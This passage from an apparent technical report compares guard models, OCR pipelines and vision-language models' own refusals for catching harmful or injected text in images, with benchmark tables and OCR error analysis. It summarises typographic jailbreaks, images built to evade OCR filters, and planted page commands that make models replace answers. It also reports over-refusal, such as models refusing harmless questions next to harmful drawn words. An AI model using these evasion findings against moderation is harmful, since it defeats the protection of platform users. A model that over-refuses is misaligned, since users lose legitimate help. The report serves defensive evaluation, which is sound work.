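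| Guard | Rise on harmful images | Rise on harmless images |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 84 | 69 |
| Qwen3Guard | 80 | 70 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 9 |
| ThinkGuard | 69 | 26 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 17 | 28 |

With the transcript, all four text guards caught most of the harmful images they had previously missed, but the increase in false alarms varied about eightfold between guards. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard blocked harmless images nearly as often as harmful ones. Llama Guard 3's block rate rose 70 points on harmful images and only 9 on harmless ones. The harmless requests came from a collection of alarming-sounding requests, so ordinary traffic would probably trigger fewer false alarms in every row.

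Compared with the August figures, Llama Guard 3 with a transcript looks like a serious rival to GuardReasoner-VL, which blocked 99 of 100 harmful images and 81 of 100 alarming but harmless ones. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different images, but it suggests that the choice of guard can matter more than whether to use a transcript or a vision guard, at least when the message is entirely in the words.

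GuardReasoner-VL already receives the image, but adding the transcript still raised the share of images it flagged by 17 points for harmful images and 28 points for harmless ones. The guard may have failed to read some of the harder images, or it may respond more strictly to words when they arrive as text. The larger rise on harmless images fits the second explanation, though both may be true. An operator could run a vision guard and a transcript together, but this result suggests that false alarms may rise faster than catches.

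The experiment used a vision-language model both to transcribe the text and to describe the scene, so it tested something between a conventional OCR pipeline and a vision guard. The transcripts kept 79.6% of the main words in the original requests. When the model reworded the transcript before WildGuard checked it, WildGuard's block rate on harmful images fell from 92% to 42%, so it is best to give the guard the transcript unchanged.

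Defenses against harmful text in images can still miss typed requests in unfamiliar forms. Zhang and colleagues counted a request as broken if any of eleven methods got an answer to it, and five of those methods used typed text. Even with transcription and a step that restated each request in plain language, the best guard left 68% of requests broken on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 70% on InternVL3. A vision guard would face the same problem, since reading images doesn't help it understand an unfamiliar form of typed text.

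### How current guards compare

GuardReasoner-VL is only one vision guard, and others do much worse on some tests. The broadest recent comparison is the one that Bai and colleagues published with SingGuard in June 2026. It uses F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 can flatter a guard that flags too much. On KidsNanny's 44 images, ShieldGemma 2's F1 works out at 0.70, while flagging every image would have scored 0.72. With that in mind, these are the average scores on six sets of images without text and on eight sets that combine images with requests or answers:

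| Model | Images alone | Images with text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| LLaVAShield | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.1, prompted as a guard | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| SingGuard-8B | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Llama Guard 3 Vision scored 0.0025 on pictures of weapons and 0.19 on pictures of violence. Bai and colleagues attribute results like these to training mainly on text, and argue for training guards on a balanced set of images. Another possible reason is that Meta designed Llama Guard 3 Vision to check conversations about images, so a photograph of a rifle with no question attached may not break any rule it learned. That would explain the weapons score, but the guard also had the lowest average on images with text, a task closer to its intended job.

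None of these averages separately measures how well a model handles words drawn in an image. The closest test is Hateful Memes, a collection of captioned pictures, on which GuardReasoner-VL scored 0.87, the highest of the open models. In Bai and colleagues' results, every model did worse on at least one of the other five image tests, although they call Hateful Memes the hardest for every model.

Their new benchmark, SingGuard-Bench, includes typographic images but pools them with other attacks, such as requests split between a picture and its caption. GuardReasoner-VL caught only 37% of the harmful items in that pool, while SingGuard-8B caught 92%. A guard that blocks 99 of 100 plainly drawn requests can therefore miss most of a more varied set, although the pooled figure doesn't show which kinds of attack it missed.

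The benchmark's image section is more useful than the F1 averages because false-positive rates can be worked out from it. It has 10,697 harmful images and 29,966 harmless ones on sensitive subjects. The published precision and recall imply these rates:

| Guard | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 53% | 8% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 72% | 12% |
| SingGuard-8B | 96% | 15% |
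| LLaVAShield | 99% | 68% |

LLaVAShield has the best recall but flags two in three harmless images. SingGuard-8B does well on both measures, but Ant Group built both the guard and the benchmark and ran the comparison. It also trained SingGuard on the training portions of several public collections that it used for testing. It kept the test portions separate, which is normal practice, but a guard still benefits from learning a collection's style and labelling habits.

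The results also appear to contain at least one copying error. The image results for the mid-sized SingGuard-4B match its results on a test of multilingual typed prompts to four decimal places, and the reported accuracy doesn't fit the precision and recall. The comparison also omits OpenAI's moderation service. Operators can use these figures to decide which guards to try, but they would still need to test them on typographic images from their own platform.

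### Does the verdict depend on the words?

A vision guard might flag the right image for the wrong reason. It could react to a warning-coloured box, or to the general look of a screenshot, and be correct often enough to score well. An explanation written by the same model may not reveal this. The SingGuard team saw a version of this problem in training. After the model produced "safe" or "unsafe", its reasoning tended to justify that word instead of checking the rules afresh. The team changed the training so that rewards no longer directly reinforced the opening word.

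Lee and Choi (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, tested whether models can point to their evidence when they detect prompt injection on web pages. A model received a user's instruction and a screenshot, decided whether any text on the page was meant to divert an assistant from that instruction, and drew a box around that text. The benchmark has 9,954 instruction-screenshot pairs made from real web pages. Lee and Choi inserted the injected text themselves, so they knew exactly which pixels it occupied.

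They tested six general vision-language models prompted to act as guards. For detection, they used average precision, which summarises how well a model's scores rank harmful cases above the rest. A model with no skill would score 0.620. They also counted the share of attacks that a model both flagged and located with a box that overlapped the true region reasonably well.

They also tested whether the verdict changed when the evidence did. In one test, they rewrote the user's instruction to ask for exactly what the quoted text said. In the other, they kept the instruction and replaced the planted words with harmless ones in the same place and style. A model that had correctly flagged the original should have passed both edited versions.

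| Model | Average precision | Attacks flagged and located | Passed after the instruction changed | Passed after the words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 0.886 | 64.0% | 99.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.769 | 45.3% | 58.7% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.752 | 42.6% | 55.2% | 60.8% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.751 | 4.7% | 29.9% | 65.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.726 | 1.8% | 52.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.709 | 20.1% | 89.8% | 46.3% |

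Qwen3-VL-8B and Llama-4-Scout are practically tied on detection, yet Qwen3-VL-8B located nine times as many attacks. Llama-4-Scout still quoted the right text 91.3% of the time, so it was reading the words but putting the box in the wrong place. Lee and Choi corrected some of these boxes automatically by asking the model to transcribe the text inside its own box and, if that didn't match its quotation, rebuilding the box around the quoted words. Under a stricter standard of overlap, this raised the share of Llama-4-Scout's detections with a good box from 3.8% to 32.7%. Gemma-3-27B had a deeper problem, since it quoted the right text only 42.5% of the time and often flagged ordinary parts of the page.

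The last column is the most relevant to the objection. After the researchers replaced the offending words, the best model still flagged about one page in five, and Gemma-3-27B flagged more than three in four. Many of those flags were based on something other than the meaning of the planted words, possibly the look of the inserted text or other text on the page that the model mistook for an attack.

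These findings don't transfer directly to the guards in the earlier comparisons. Lee and Choi studied general models looking for planted instructions, and they list tests of dedicated guards as future work. Models also generated the study's examples and labels, with only limited checking by people. The August experiment offers partial evidence about dedicated guards, because Zhang and colleagues drew its harmless requests in the same way as the harmful ones. GuardReasoner-VL blocked 99 of the harmful images and 11 of the ordinary harmless ones, so its verdicts must have depended on the words rather than the look of a page of text. It also blocked 81 of the alarming but harmless images, which suggests that it often responded to alarming words rather than to what the person was asking.

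An operator can run the same kind of check before buying a guard, by pairing typographic images that the guard should flag with copies that have the same layout but harmless words. The change in wording can be as small as the one between "No bicycles in the stairwell" and "Bicycles in the stairwell". If the guard gives both versions the same verdict, it is not using the difference between them, whatever explanation it writes.

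## Rely on the assistant's own refusals and check what it produces

When a guard checks images for an AI assistant, the guard and the assistant sometimes read the same picture differently. A harmful request gets through when the assistant can make out words that the guard missed or misjudged. Developers who favour a third approach therefore want the assistant itself to refuse harmful requests, whether typed or in an image, and want its output checked too.

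The argument for relying on the assistant's own refusals is that if it can read a request in an image well enough to answer it, it can also read it well enough to refuse. If it can't make out the words, it has no request to answer. The argument for checking the output is that a chat assistant replies in typed text, which a text-only guard can read, even when the request arrives as a screenshot, a photographed note or a meme.

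Suppose the manager of the flats adds an assistant that helps tenants write notices, but doesn't want it to write house rules. A tenant sends it a screenshot with the words "Write a rule against bicycles in the stairwell". A text-only guard on the input receives an empty field, but the assistant can still read the request and decline. If it complies, its answer, "Bicycles are not allowed in the stairwell", is typed text, so the guard that held the first tenant's typed post can hold this too.

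Gong and colleagues defend relying on the assistant's own refusals. They tested OCR as a defence for open models and also sent their requests to GPT-4V, which already had OpenAI's OCR tool in front of it. Typed requests succeeded 18% of the time and requests in images 34%. With images designed to get past the OCR tool, the rate rose to 70%. They conclude that while models lack safety training for text in images, relying only on outside tools "may be temporary". Outsiders can't see which of OpenAI's checks stopped a request, so we can only infer how much the OCR tool affected these figures. Still, the model behind the checks answered at least 70% of the requests in the last test, so its own refusals were weak.

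### Refusals learned from typed text

In 2023 and 2024, many open models lacked the refusals this approach needs. Gong and colleagues' images drew harmful answers from six of them 82.50% of the time on average. Developers had typically added a vision encoder to a language model already safety-trained on typed text, and that training often did not cover the same words in an image.

*MultiTrust* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared 21 models on a range of safety and reliability tests. Harmful requests placed in images, without a specially designed prompt, succeeded 80% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 and 71% on InternLM-XC2. GPT-4V and Claude 3 refused nearly all harmful requests in the same group of tests, but these were commercial services whose developers may also have run filters around the model.

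Two of the open models, MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl2, use the same language model, Llama 2. MiniGPT-4 refused 79.5% of jailbreak prompts rendered as screenshots, while mPLUG-Owl2 refused 14.5%. MiniGPT-4's developers left Llama 2 unchanged, but mPLUG-Owl2's trained it further on images. The extra training seems to have improved the model's understanding of images, since mPLUG-Owl2 correctly identified risks in them 81% of the time, compared with 43% for MiniGPT-4. Zhang, Huang and colleagues conclude that training on images can badly damage a language model's original refusals. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

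Success rates on MiniGPT-4 also depended heavily on the test. In *MultiTrust*, only 1.5% of the drawn jailbreaks worked. Gong and colleagues sent different requests five times each, and MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 90% of the requests.

Gong and colleagues also tried to make the models refuse without retraining them. They extended the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, with an order to look for text in the image and refuse if it was harmful. The attack's success rate fell from 90% to 80% on MiniGPT-4 and from 82% to 64% on CogVLM, but stayed at 92% on LLaVA. Adding visual noise to the images lowered the success rate by at most six points. With the noise, each model also got one or two fewer answers right on 30 ordinary questions about pictures.

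### Newer models and the same request

Results from 2025 and 2026 are better, although part of the improvement comes from more careful counting. Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Seeing the Threat*, point out that many studies treat every response that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. They sorted responses into finer groups. These are their results for four open models on requests from Gong and colleagues' collection:

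| Model | Refused | Answered in part | Did not follow the request | Answered in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL 2.5 | 52% | 24% | 2% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 18% | 22% | 0% | 60% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 20% | 30% | 2% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 10% | 2% | 84% | 4% |

If every response other than a refusal counted as a success, attacks on Llama 3.2 Vision would have a 90% success rate, but the model fully answered only 4% of the requests. Most of its responses were irrelevant. When Ren and colleagues asked it to read the text in an image, it replied that it couldn't identify people, though the image contained no personal information. A model like this gives few harmful answers, but it is also of little use to someone with a harmless screenshot.

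An assistant may understand a request in an image well enough to answer it without recognising it well enough to refuse. LLaVA-1.5 couldn't copy out the words in the images accurately, but it answered nearly half of the requests in full. When Ren and colleagues matched its internal representation of an image to the nearest words in its vocabulary, they found terms related to the request. This weakens the argument that an assistant either reads a request or has nothing to answer.

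Some of the full answers are not obviously harmful. Models are supposed to refuse the collection's requests for medical, legal and financial advice, including a question about remedies for high blood pressure that commercial assistants usually answer with a warning. The success rates fell when Ren and colleagues removed the advice questions.

The most direct comparison of typed requests and requests written in images is in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers sent 472 harmful requests to ten open models, once as typed text and once as words in an image with a neutral typed question, which was the same for every request. They also paired the images with unrelated, harmless typed questions. GPT-4o judged whether each response was a refusal.

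| Model | Refused typed requests | Refused drawn requests | Refused a harmless question beside harmful drawn words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 100.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5% | 93.9% | 10.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 99.5% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% | 97.6% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 95.1% | 42.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 89.2% | 19.4% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9% | 87.1% | 18.3% |
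| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 78.8% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 72.3% | 59.9% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 61.7% | 11.7% |

On average, the models refused 92.6% of the typed requests and 87.5% of the drawn ones. Three models account for most of that gap, with differences of 12 to 18 points, while Gemma-4-31B refused more drawn requests than typed ones. Not every open model refuses drawn requests this often. Pixtral, with no guard in front of it, answered 60% of the drawn requests in the August experiment.

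The last column shows that harmful words in a picture can make a model refuse harmless questions. Without an image, the models refused between 0.9% and 6.1% of these questions. With harmful words in the picture, Qwen3-VL-32B refused more than half, which would frustrate a moderator who uploads an abusive screenshot and asks for help with something else. Qwen3.5-9B refused every drawn request but only about one in ten of the harmless questions, so a model can be strict about drawn requests without refusing most harmless questions that accompany them.

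Li and colleagues think that once a model has read the words in an image, those words trigger the refusals it learned from typed text. When they replaced the words with a harmful picture and kept the neutral question, InternVL3.5-8B's refusal rate dropped from 89.2% to 57.8%. They also found a small group of neurons in each model, 88 on average, that drive refusals of typed requests. Switching these off also reduced refusals under every image condition. This supports a shared mechanism and would help explain why models that read well now often refuse well too.

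In one recent test, requests were less likely to succeed as images than as typed text. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) sent 1,000 prompts to four models, both as typed text and as images that varied in appearance. The last column of the table below gives each model's highest success rate across the text sizes tested.

| Model | Typed prompts answered | Drawn prompts answered |
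|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 48.2% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0% | 75.5% |

These rates are much higher than Li and colleagues' refusals would suggest because the prompts came from a collection already modified to defeat safety training, mostly in typed form. About 23% of them contained character strings that a program had optimised against models reading typed text. GPT-4o answered 76.4% of that group when they were typed and 4.9% when they were shown as images, which accounts for more than half of its overall gap between the two formats. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 also answered fewer ordinary jailbreaks as images (21.0%) than as typed text (42.8%), so the optimised strings can't be the whole explanation. Balakrishnan and colleagues also turned off the cloud provider's guardrails for the three commercial models, so the figures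 describe the models and not the products people use.

*The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) reports that a model's refusals also depend on whether the user has attached an image, and on properties of the image unrelated to the request. Li and colleagues found that a blank image raised Qwen3-VL-2B's refusals of typed requests from 85.6% to 95.6% and lowered GLM-4.1V's from 79.2% to 71.8%. An operator who compares typed requests with requests drawn in an image should therefore attach a blank image to the typed ones, because otherwise the difference in refusals may come mostly from the presence of an image.

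### Reading an instruction without following it

A model that doesn't act on words in a picture may have failed to read them, refused them, or read them and treated them as part of the picture. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* helps to separate these cases, but it studies prompt injection rather than harmful requests, and a model that ignores a planted command isn't refusing its user.

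The researchers planted commands in documents that the models had to answer questions about. The commands told the model to add a line after its answer, put the answer in a particular format, or replace it with a fixed phrase. A single average would have hidden weaknesses in two of the models. In a comparison of page images with OCR transcripts, which covered only added lines and formatting, Qwen3-VL-8B almost never followed commands from page images. But it followed the command to replace its answer in 77.96% of page images, not far below the 98.73% for typed text. The other five models replaced their answers in at most 1.12% of page images, but one of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, followed about half of the added-line and formatting commands in page images.

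To test whether the models could read the commands, the researchers asked them to copy out the planted passage. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly copied about two-thirds of the added-line commands from page images, but followed none of those when it answered the user's question about the same pages. GPT-5-nano copied about half of the added-line and formatting commands and followed none of them. For these two kinds of command, the models' inability to read the page explains only some of the cases where they didn't follow the command.

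This is limited evidence about harmful requests, because the user did not ask for the planted commands and the system prompt told the models that commands in the document had no authority. A user who sends a screenshot of their own request wants an answer, and an assistant that ignores planted commands may still give one. An operator has to test both cases.

The study gives stronger support for sending a transcript only to the filter. Correcting the OCR errors in the planted passage raised the share of commands the model followed by only 3.33 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. A planted command can therefore work even in a badly spelled transcript. Labelling the transcript as untrusted may not be enough, since the system prompt in these tests already described the document that way.

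Withholding the text can make answers worse. On questions that required two passages from a document, Qwen3-VL-8B's score with page images was only 62% of its score with typed text. The other five models kept at least 89% of their scores, so whether to withhold the text depends on how well the assistant reads pages.

Page images are also a limited defence. When an attacker could try eight versions of the added-line command, the gap between attack success rates on text and on images for Qwen3-VL-8B shrank from 37 points to 3. A command in an image is also hard to remove once the model has processed it. Blocking Qwen3-VL-8B from using the part of its input that held the command stopped every typed command, but it reduced the success rate of added-line commands in images only from 53% to 47%, because the vision encoder had already spread information about the command across the rest of the page.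 A tool that removes suspicious text would probably have to cover it in the picture before the model processes the image.

### Checks on the written answer

Typed answers are easier to check than images, but none of these studies directly measured how many harmful answers a filter would catch. The closest evidence is from Gong and colleagues, who had the answers of three models judged both by people and by an automated judge, a model that classifies responses as harmful or not.

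| Model | Success rate judged by people | Success rate judged by a model |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 92% | 72% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 90% | 72% |
| CogVLM | 82% | 64% |

An output filter does much the same job as this judge. If people agreed with every harmful verdict the judge gave, it caught 78% to 80% of the successful attacks. That is only a rough guide to how a current filter would perform, because the judge is several years old, the rates count requests rather than individual answers, and the table has no false-positive rate on harmless answers.

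Ren and colleagues found that InternVL 2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL gave partial answers, supplying some of the requested content and withholding the rest, in 24% and 22% of cases respectively. A filter that looks for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would let many of these through. They instead had GPT-4o-mini rate how specific and helpful each response was on a five-point scale, three times per response, and took the majority verdict. An operator could use a similar scale to allow vague answers and block detailed ones, but would have to choose the cut-off for each subject.

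An answer can also look harmless without the question. Suppose a tenant asks in a screenshot whether to post a ban on bicycles in the stairwell, and the assistant replies "Yes, put it up today". The reply doesn't state the ban, so a text guard that checks only the reply has nothing to flag. Judging the reply requires the question, which is in the image, so this check needs a transcript or a vision guard, with the same risk of misreading as before. A filter for harmful content would also miss many planted commands, because an attacker can use them to replace the answer with a polite but useless sentence, which breaks no content rule.

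### Words that an image generator draws

Checking output loses its main advantage with an image generator, because the answer is a picture. The generator's refusals may also be weaker than a chat assistant's. In a pilot test of a Gemini image model, *TYPO* (2026) found that the model fulfilled more harmful requests when asked to answer with an image than with text, with an average gap of 43.8%.

Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, tested how well existing tools detect harmful content in generated pictures. They used a language model to turn ordinary news captions into harmful image prompts in five categories, then ran the prompts through five open image generators with their external safety filters switched off. Eight people rated 1,500 of the pictures, with at least four rating each one. They then compared these ratings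 with the verdicts of OpenAI's moderation service, Amazon Rekognition and Google's ShieldGemma. The table shows the share of harmful pictures that each tool missed.

| Category | OpenAI | Rekognition | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 31.4% | 36.6% | 62.8% |
| Sexual content | 69.6% | 29.3% | 79.9% |
| Self-harm | 85.1% | 35.1% | 41.5% |
| Hate speech | 95.7% | 93.2% | 44.0% |
| Stereotypes | 91.8% | 100.0% | 68.3% |

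The researchers used a score of 0.5 as the threshold for every tool, which explains some of the misses. They also measured how often each tool scored a harmful picture above a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On this measure, OpenAI's service reached 0.95 for self-harm and 0.92 for sexual content, so a lower threshold would have caught many more harmful pictures in those categories. Lowering the threshold would do little for hate speech, where OpenAI's service reached 0.49, or for stereotypes, where all three tools were between 0.46 and 0.49.

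OpenAI's result on hate speech is unsurprising because the service scores hate only in text, so Giakoumoglou and colleagues used its highest score in any other category. ShieldGemma missed the fewest hateful pictures, but only 22.4% of the pictures it flagged were hateful, compared with about 16% if it had flagged pictures at random. The raters, who all had a Greek cultural background, agreed less about hate speech and stereotypes than about violence. Other raters might have agreed with the tool on some of the "misses" in those categories.

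Some of the pictures that all three tools missed contain hateful words. Giakoumoglou and colleagues note that generated text can be misspelled, distorted or set at odd angles, which may keep moderation tools from catching part of the meaning. They based this on looking at examples and didn't measure how often words were present or how much the words contributed to the misses. Their test also had no separate step to extract words from the pictures.

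Kumar and colleagues' test of drawn offensive words fills part of that gap, because only the words made their pictures offensive, and both visual filters missed most of them. Neither study tried filtering finished pictures with OCR followed by a text guard, though Kumar and colleagues used that combination to score the generators.

The operator of a generator can also check the prompt, which a social network doesn't have. In Giakoumoglou and colleagues' test, an average of 68.6% of the harmful prompts contained at least one word from a simple profanity list, so even a crude check would have stopped many of them. But the language model that wrote the prompts had been told to be blunt, and people trying to avoid a filter would choose their words more carefully.

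The prompt can also help a guard check the finished picture. If a tenant asks for a poster saying "No bicycles in the stairwell" and the generator draws "No bicycels in the stairwel", a guard that receives both the prompt and the transcript can work out the intended words, which tenants will still read correctly. The prompt doesn't help if the words come from a picture the user uploaded for editing, or if the generator added them without being asked.

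## Can the checker read what the audience reads? Distorted, handwritten and faint text

An assistant that refuses harmful requests by itself reads them with the same model that would answer them. A separate check uses different software, which may read the image better or worse than the assistant does. OCR engines and vision guards that handle clean print almost perfectly can fail on a tilted photograph, a handwritten note or lettering over a busy picture.

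A misread word lets harm through only when the intended reader, whether a person or a model, can make out the text and the checker can't. The four possible combinations are:

| | Checker can read the text | Checker can't read the text |
|---|---|---|
| **Audience can read it** | The verdict depends on how well the checker judges the words | Harmful text gets through |
| **Audience can't read it** | The checker may block an image for words that reach nobody | The words reach nobody, so there is nothing to catch |

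Whether a checker needs to read the text in a picture depends on who or what receives it. Suppose a tenant posts a photo of a scrawled note that says "No bicycles in the stairwell" on a notice board. The neighbours can read it, so the notice board's checker has to read it too. If the tenant sends the photo to an assistant whose model can't decipher the scrawl, it doesn't matter if the checker can't either. With faint print, the checker may need to read the text for the assistant but not for the notice board, because a model can sometimes pick out text that people overlook.

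An error rate for the checker alone therefore doesn't show how much harmful text it would let through. The most informative tests give the same images to both the checker and the audience, but few studies do this.

### Counting wrong letters

Researchers usually measure reading mistakes with the character error rate. *Design Considerations in Low-Resource Archival OCR* (2026) gives the standard formula:

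character error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of characters the software replaced with wrong ones, D the number it dropped, I the number it added, and N the number in the true text. S, D and I come from the smallest set of edits that turns the true text into the software's output.

"No bicycles in the stairwell" has 28 characters, including spaces. If an OCR engine returns "No bicyeles in the stairwell", it has replaced one character, so the character error rate is 1/28, or 3.6%. The word error rate, which counts whole words in the same way, is 1/5, or 20%.

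A word list would miss "bicyeles", while a classifier built on a language model would probably still understand the sentence. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which language models recovered scrambled words at close to human rates. If the engine instead returned "So bicycles in the stairwell", the error rate would still be 3.6%, but the word list would find its match and the language model would receive a sentence with no ban in it.

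Exact matching breaks down quickly as reading errors increase. If an engine misreads each letter independently with probability c, it reads an n-letter word correctly with probability (1 − c)ⁿ. For the eight letters of "bicycles", that is 92% when c is 1%, 66% when c is 5%, and 25% when c is 16%, which is about the lowest error rate in a recent test on difficult English handwriting. Real mistakes tend to cluster in the worst parts of an image, so engines read more words correctly than the formula predicts.

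The character error rate can exceed 100%, because a model that adds text can make more mistakes than the original has characters. Vision models sometimes do this by repeating a phrase. *Evaluating Cloud and Self-Hosted OCR Systems for Arabic, English, and French Documents* (2026) shows that a few such pages can dominate an average. One model, dots.ocr, had a median error rate of 6.1% per page but a mean of 37.6%, which fell to 21.7% when every page was capped at 100%. The reference transcripts came from another model, so these figures measure agreement with that model, but the point about averages still holds. An operator needs to know how many images a model fails on completely, because a text guard can't make up for those failures.

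### Strings that have to be exactly right

OCR mistakes matter most when the text has no redundancy. Negi and Beshane (2026), in *PerceptFence*, built a filter that removes secrets and personal data from shared screens before an AI assistant receives them. They generated 480 synthetic screens, including terminals, customer records and chat notifications, compressed half of them as a video call might, and read them all with Tesseract, a widely used open-source OCR engine. The screens contained 1,560 planted strings. OCR lost so much of 592 strings (38%) that the researchers' software could not recover them from the transcript.

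The planted strings were items such as access keys, phone numbers and names, not sentences. A random key has no familiar spelling or neighbouring words to help correct misread characters, so the 38% is not an estimate of how many threats or insults OCR would lose.

Negi and Beshane excluded the 592 lost strings and scored their filter on the remaining 968, of which it removed 889, or 92%. That is the right way to count if the assistant receives only the transcript, because the lost strings never reach it. If the assistant receives the picture of the screen, it may be able to read some of the 592, and the filter is known to have removed only 57% of the planted strings. The researchers list a test with a vision-language model as future work.

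Their remaining misses show that a small OCR error can defeat a fixed rule. For one type of key, OCR inserted a space or dropped a hyphen near the beginning, so the rule no longer matched. For another, all nine misses occurred because OCR turned hyphens into longer dashes. A moderation rule that looks for phone numbers or web addresses in pictures would have the same weakness.

### Small, blurred, tilted and faint print

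The available tools differ little in how well they read clean print. Lee and colleagues tested 15 systems on pages of small English type, and each misread between 0.35% and 2.04% of the words. Tesseract, at 0.40%, did as well as most of the vision models.

The tools differ more in accuracy when the image gets worse. *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (2026) tested them on the script used for Hindi, with blur, noise and low resolution. EasyOCR, a conventional engine, and the general vision models from the Qwen family were almost unaffected. DeepSeek-OCR, a vision model specialised in reading documents, had a character error rate of 3.6% on clean images, 51.9% at low resolution and 111.8% under blur, though added noise made no difference. In *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) compared 18 models and pipelines on questions about degraded documents and found that those with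 higher accuracy on clean images weren't reliably more robust. Performance fell much more on charts and tables than on ordinary documents.

Short text can also be harder for models to read, and abusive messages are often only a few words long. In *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (2026), both an OCR model and a vision-language model made the most mistakes on short lines of old print, probably because short lines offer less context.

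The April 2026 tests by Balakrishnan and colleagues come closest to measuring what an assistant can read under these conditions, but they recorded whether models answered harmful requests, not whether the models copied the words correctly. The researchers rendered the same 1,000 requests as images at twelve type sizes, then altered the images at one medium size in ten ways. The table shows the share of requests each model answered.

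| Image | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium type, unaltered | 6.0% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 43.4% |
| Low contrast | 7.6% | 14.9% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Tilted | 6.1% | 8.3% | 37.7% | 24.9% |
| Heavily blurred | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% |
| Smallest type | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |

Faint text hardly hindered any of the models, so a checker in front of them has to read faint text as well. Tilting the text halved the share of requests Mistral answered. GPT-4o's share didn't change, but it answered so few requests to begin with that a change would be hard to detect. Claude's share fell by more than half in Balakrishnan and colleagues' figures, although they describe it as relatively stable under rotation. Small differences in the table mean little, since Qwen3-VL-4B answered 48.2% of the same unaltered images in the type-size test and 43.4%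 in this one.

At the smallest type size, GPT-4o answered almost none of the requests, while Qwen3-VL-4B still answered about a quarter. If an operator set a checker's limits by what GPT-4o can read and then used it to screen images for Qwen3-VL-4B, some requests would get past the checker unread and Qwen3-VL-4B would answer them. The number is unknown because the researchers didn't run a guard on the images.

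They did look for a way to predict which images a model would act on. Some models convert both pictures and text into vectors in a shared space, so that a picture of a sentence should land near the sentence itself. Balakrishnan and colleagues measured the distance between the two:

distance = ‖ image vector / its length − text vector / its length ‖

The shorter the distance, the more often the models answered. Across type sizes, the correlation between distance and success rate ranged from −0.71 to −0.93, depending on the model and the method of producing the vectors. The researchers suggest using the distance to detect attacks during use. But the correlations come from averages over groups of images, and computing the distance requires the original text, which a moderator doesn't have. A checker could instead compare the image with its own transcript and treat a large distance as a sign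 of a misreading, though the researchers didn't test this.

### Memes and decorative lettering

Memes put text over a picture, often in an outlined typeface with uneven spacing. In *Robust Harmful Meme Detection under Missing Modalities via Shared Representation Learning*, Breiteneder, Masoudian and colleagues (2026) ran three OCR engines on a public collection of memes about COVID-19 and politics. The word error rate was 52% for PaddleOCR, 55% for EasyOCR and 81% for Tesseract, which had done well on clean pages.

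These word error rates overstate the damage to the text, because one wrong letter makes the whole word count as an error. If the mistakes were scattered evenly over five-letter words, a word error rate of 52% would correspond to a character error rate of about 14%. A language model could still make sense of much of the transcript, but a filter that matches exact words against a list would miss about half of the listed words in the text.

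To measure the effect on moderation, the researchers gave PaddleOCR's transcripts to two classifiers that combine a meme's words and picture. The scores below are F1 scores for sorting the COVID-19 memes into three levels of harm.

| Classifier | Correct text | OCR transcript | No text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOMENTA, an earlier system | 52.1 | 40.8 | 16.6 |
| Breiteneder and colleagues' model | 54.2 | 50.0 | 51.1 |

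MOMENTA relied heavily on the text, so it did worse with a bad transcript and far worse with none. The researchers' own model, trained to cope with missing text, did about as well with no text as with PaddleOCR's transcripts. This makes it robust to reading errors but also suggests that it hardly used the words. Ignoring the text would hurt performance more on a dataset whose images reveal less on their own.

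*Advancing WordArt-Oriented Scene Text Recognition* (2026) reports that text recognisers and vision-language models that do well on ordinary signs still perform poorly on artistic fonts. One reason is that many recognisers squeeze every piece of text into a fixed shape before reading it, which badly distorts irregular designs. On Arabic calligraphy, the best commercial service in *Evaluating Cloud and Self-Hosted OCR Systems for Arabic, English, and French Documents* had a character error rate of 39.9%, and Google's Document AI had 54.4%.

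Asking a vision model what style of type an image contains is unlikely to work well as a way to pick out decorative lettering for human review. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) tested 15 vision-language models on 26 fonts and found them nearly perfect at reading the words and naming their colour, but poor at recognising the style of type. Larger models were no better at recognising style.

### Misspelled words and silent corrections

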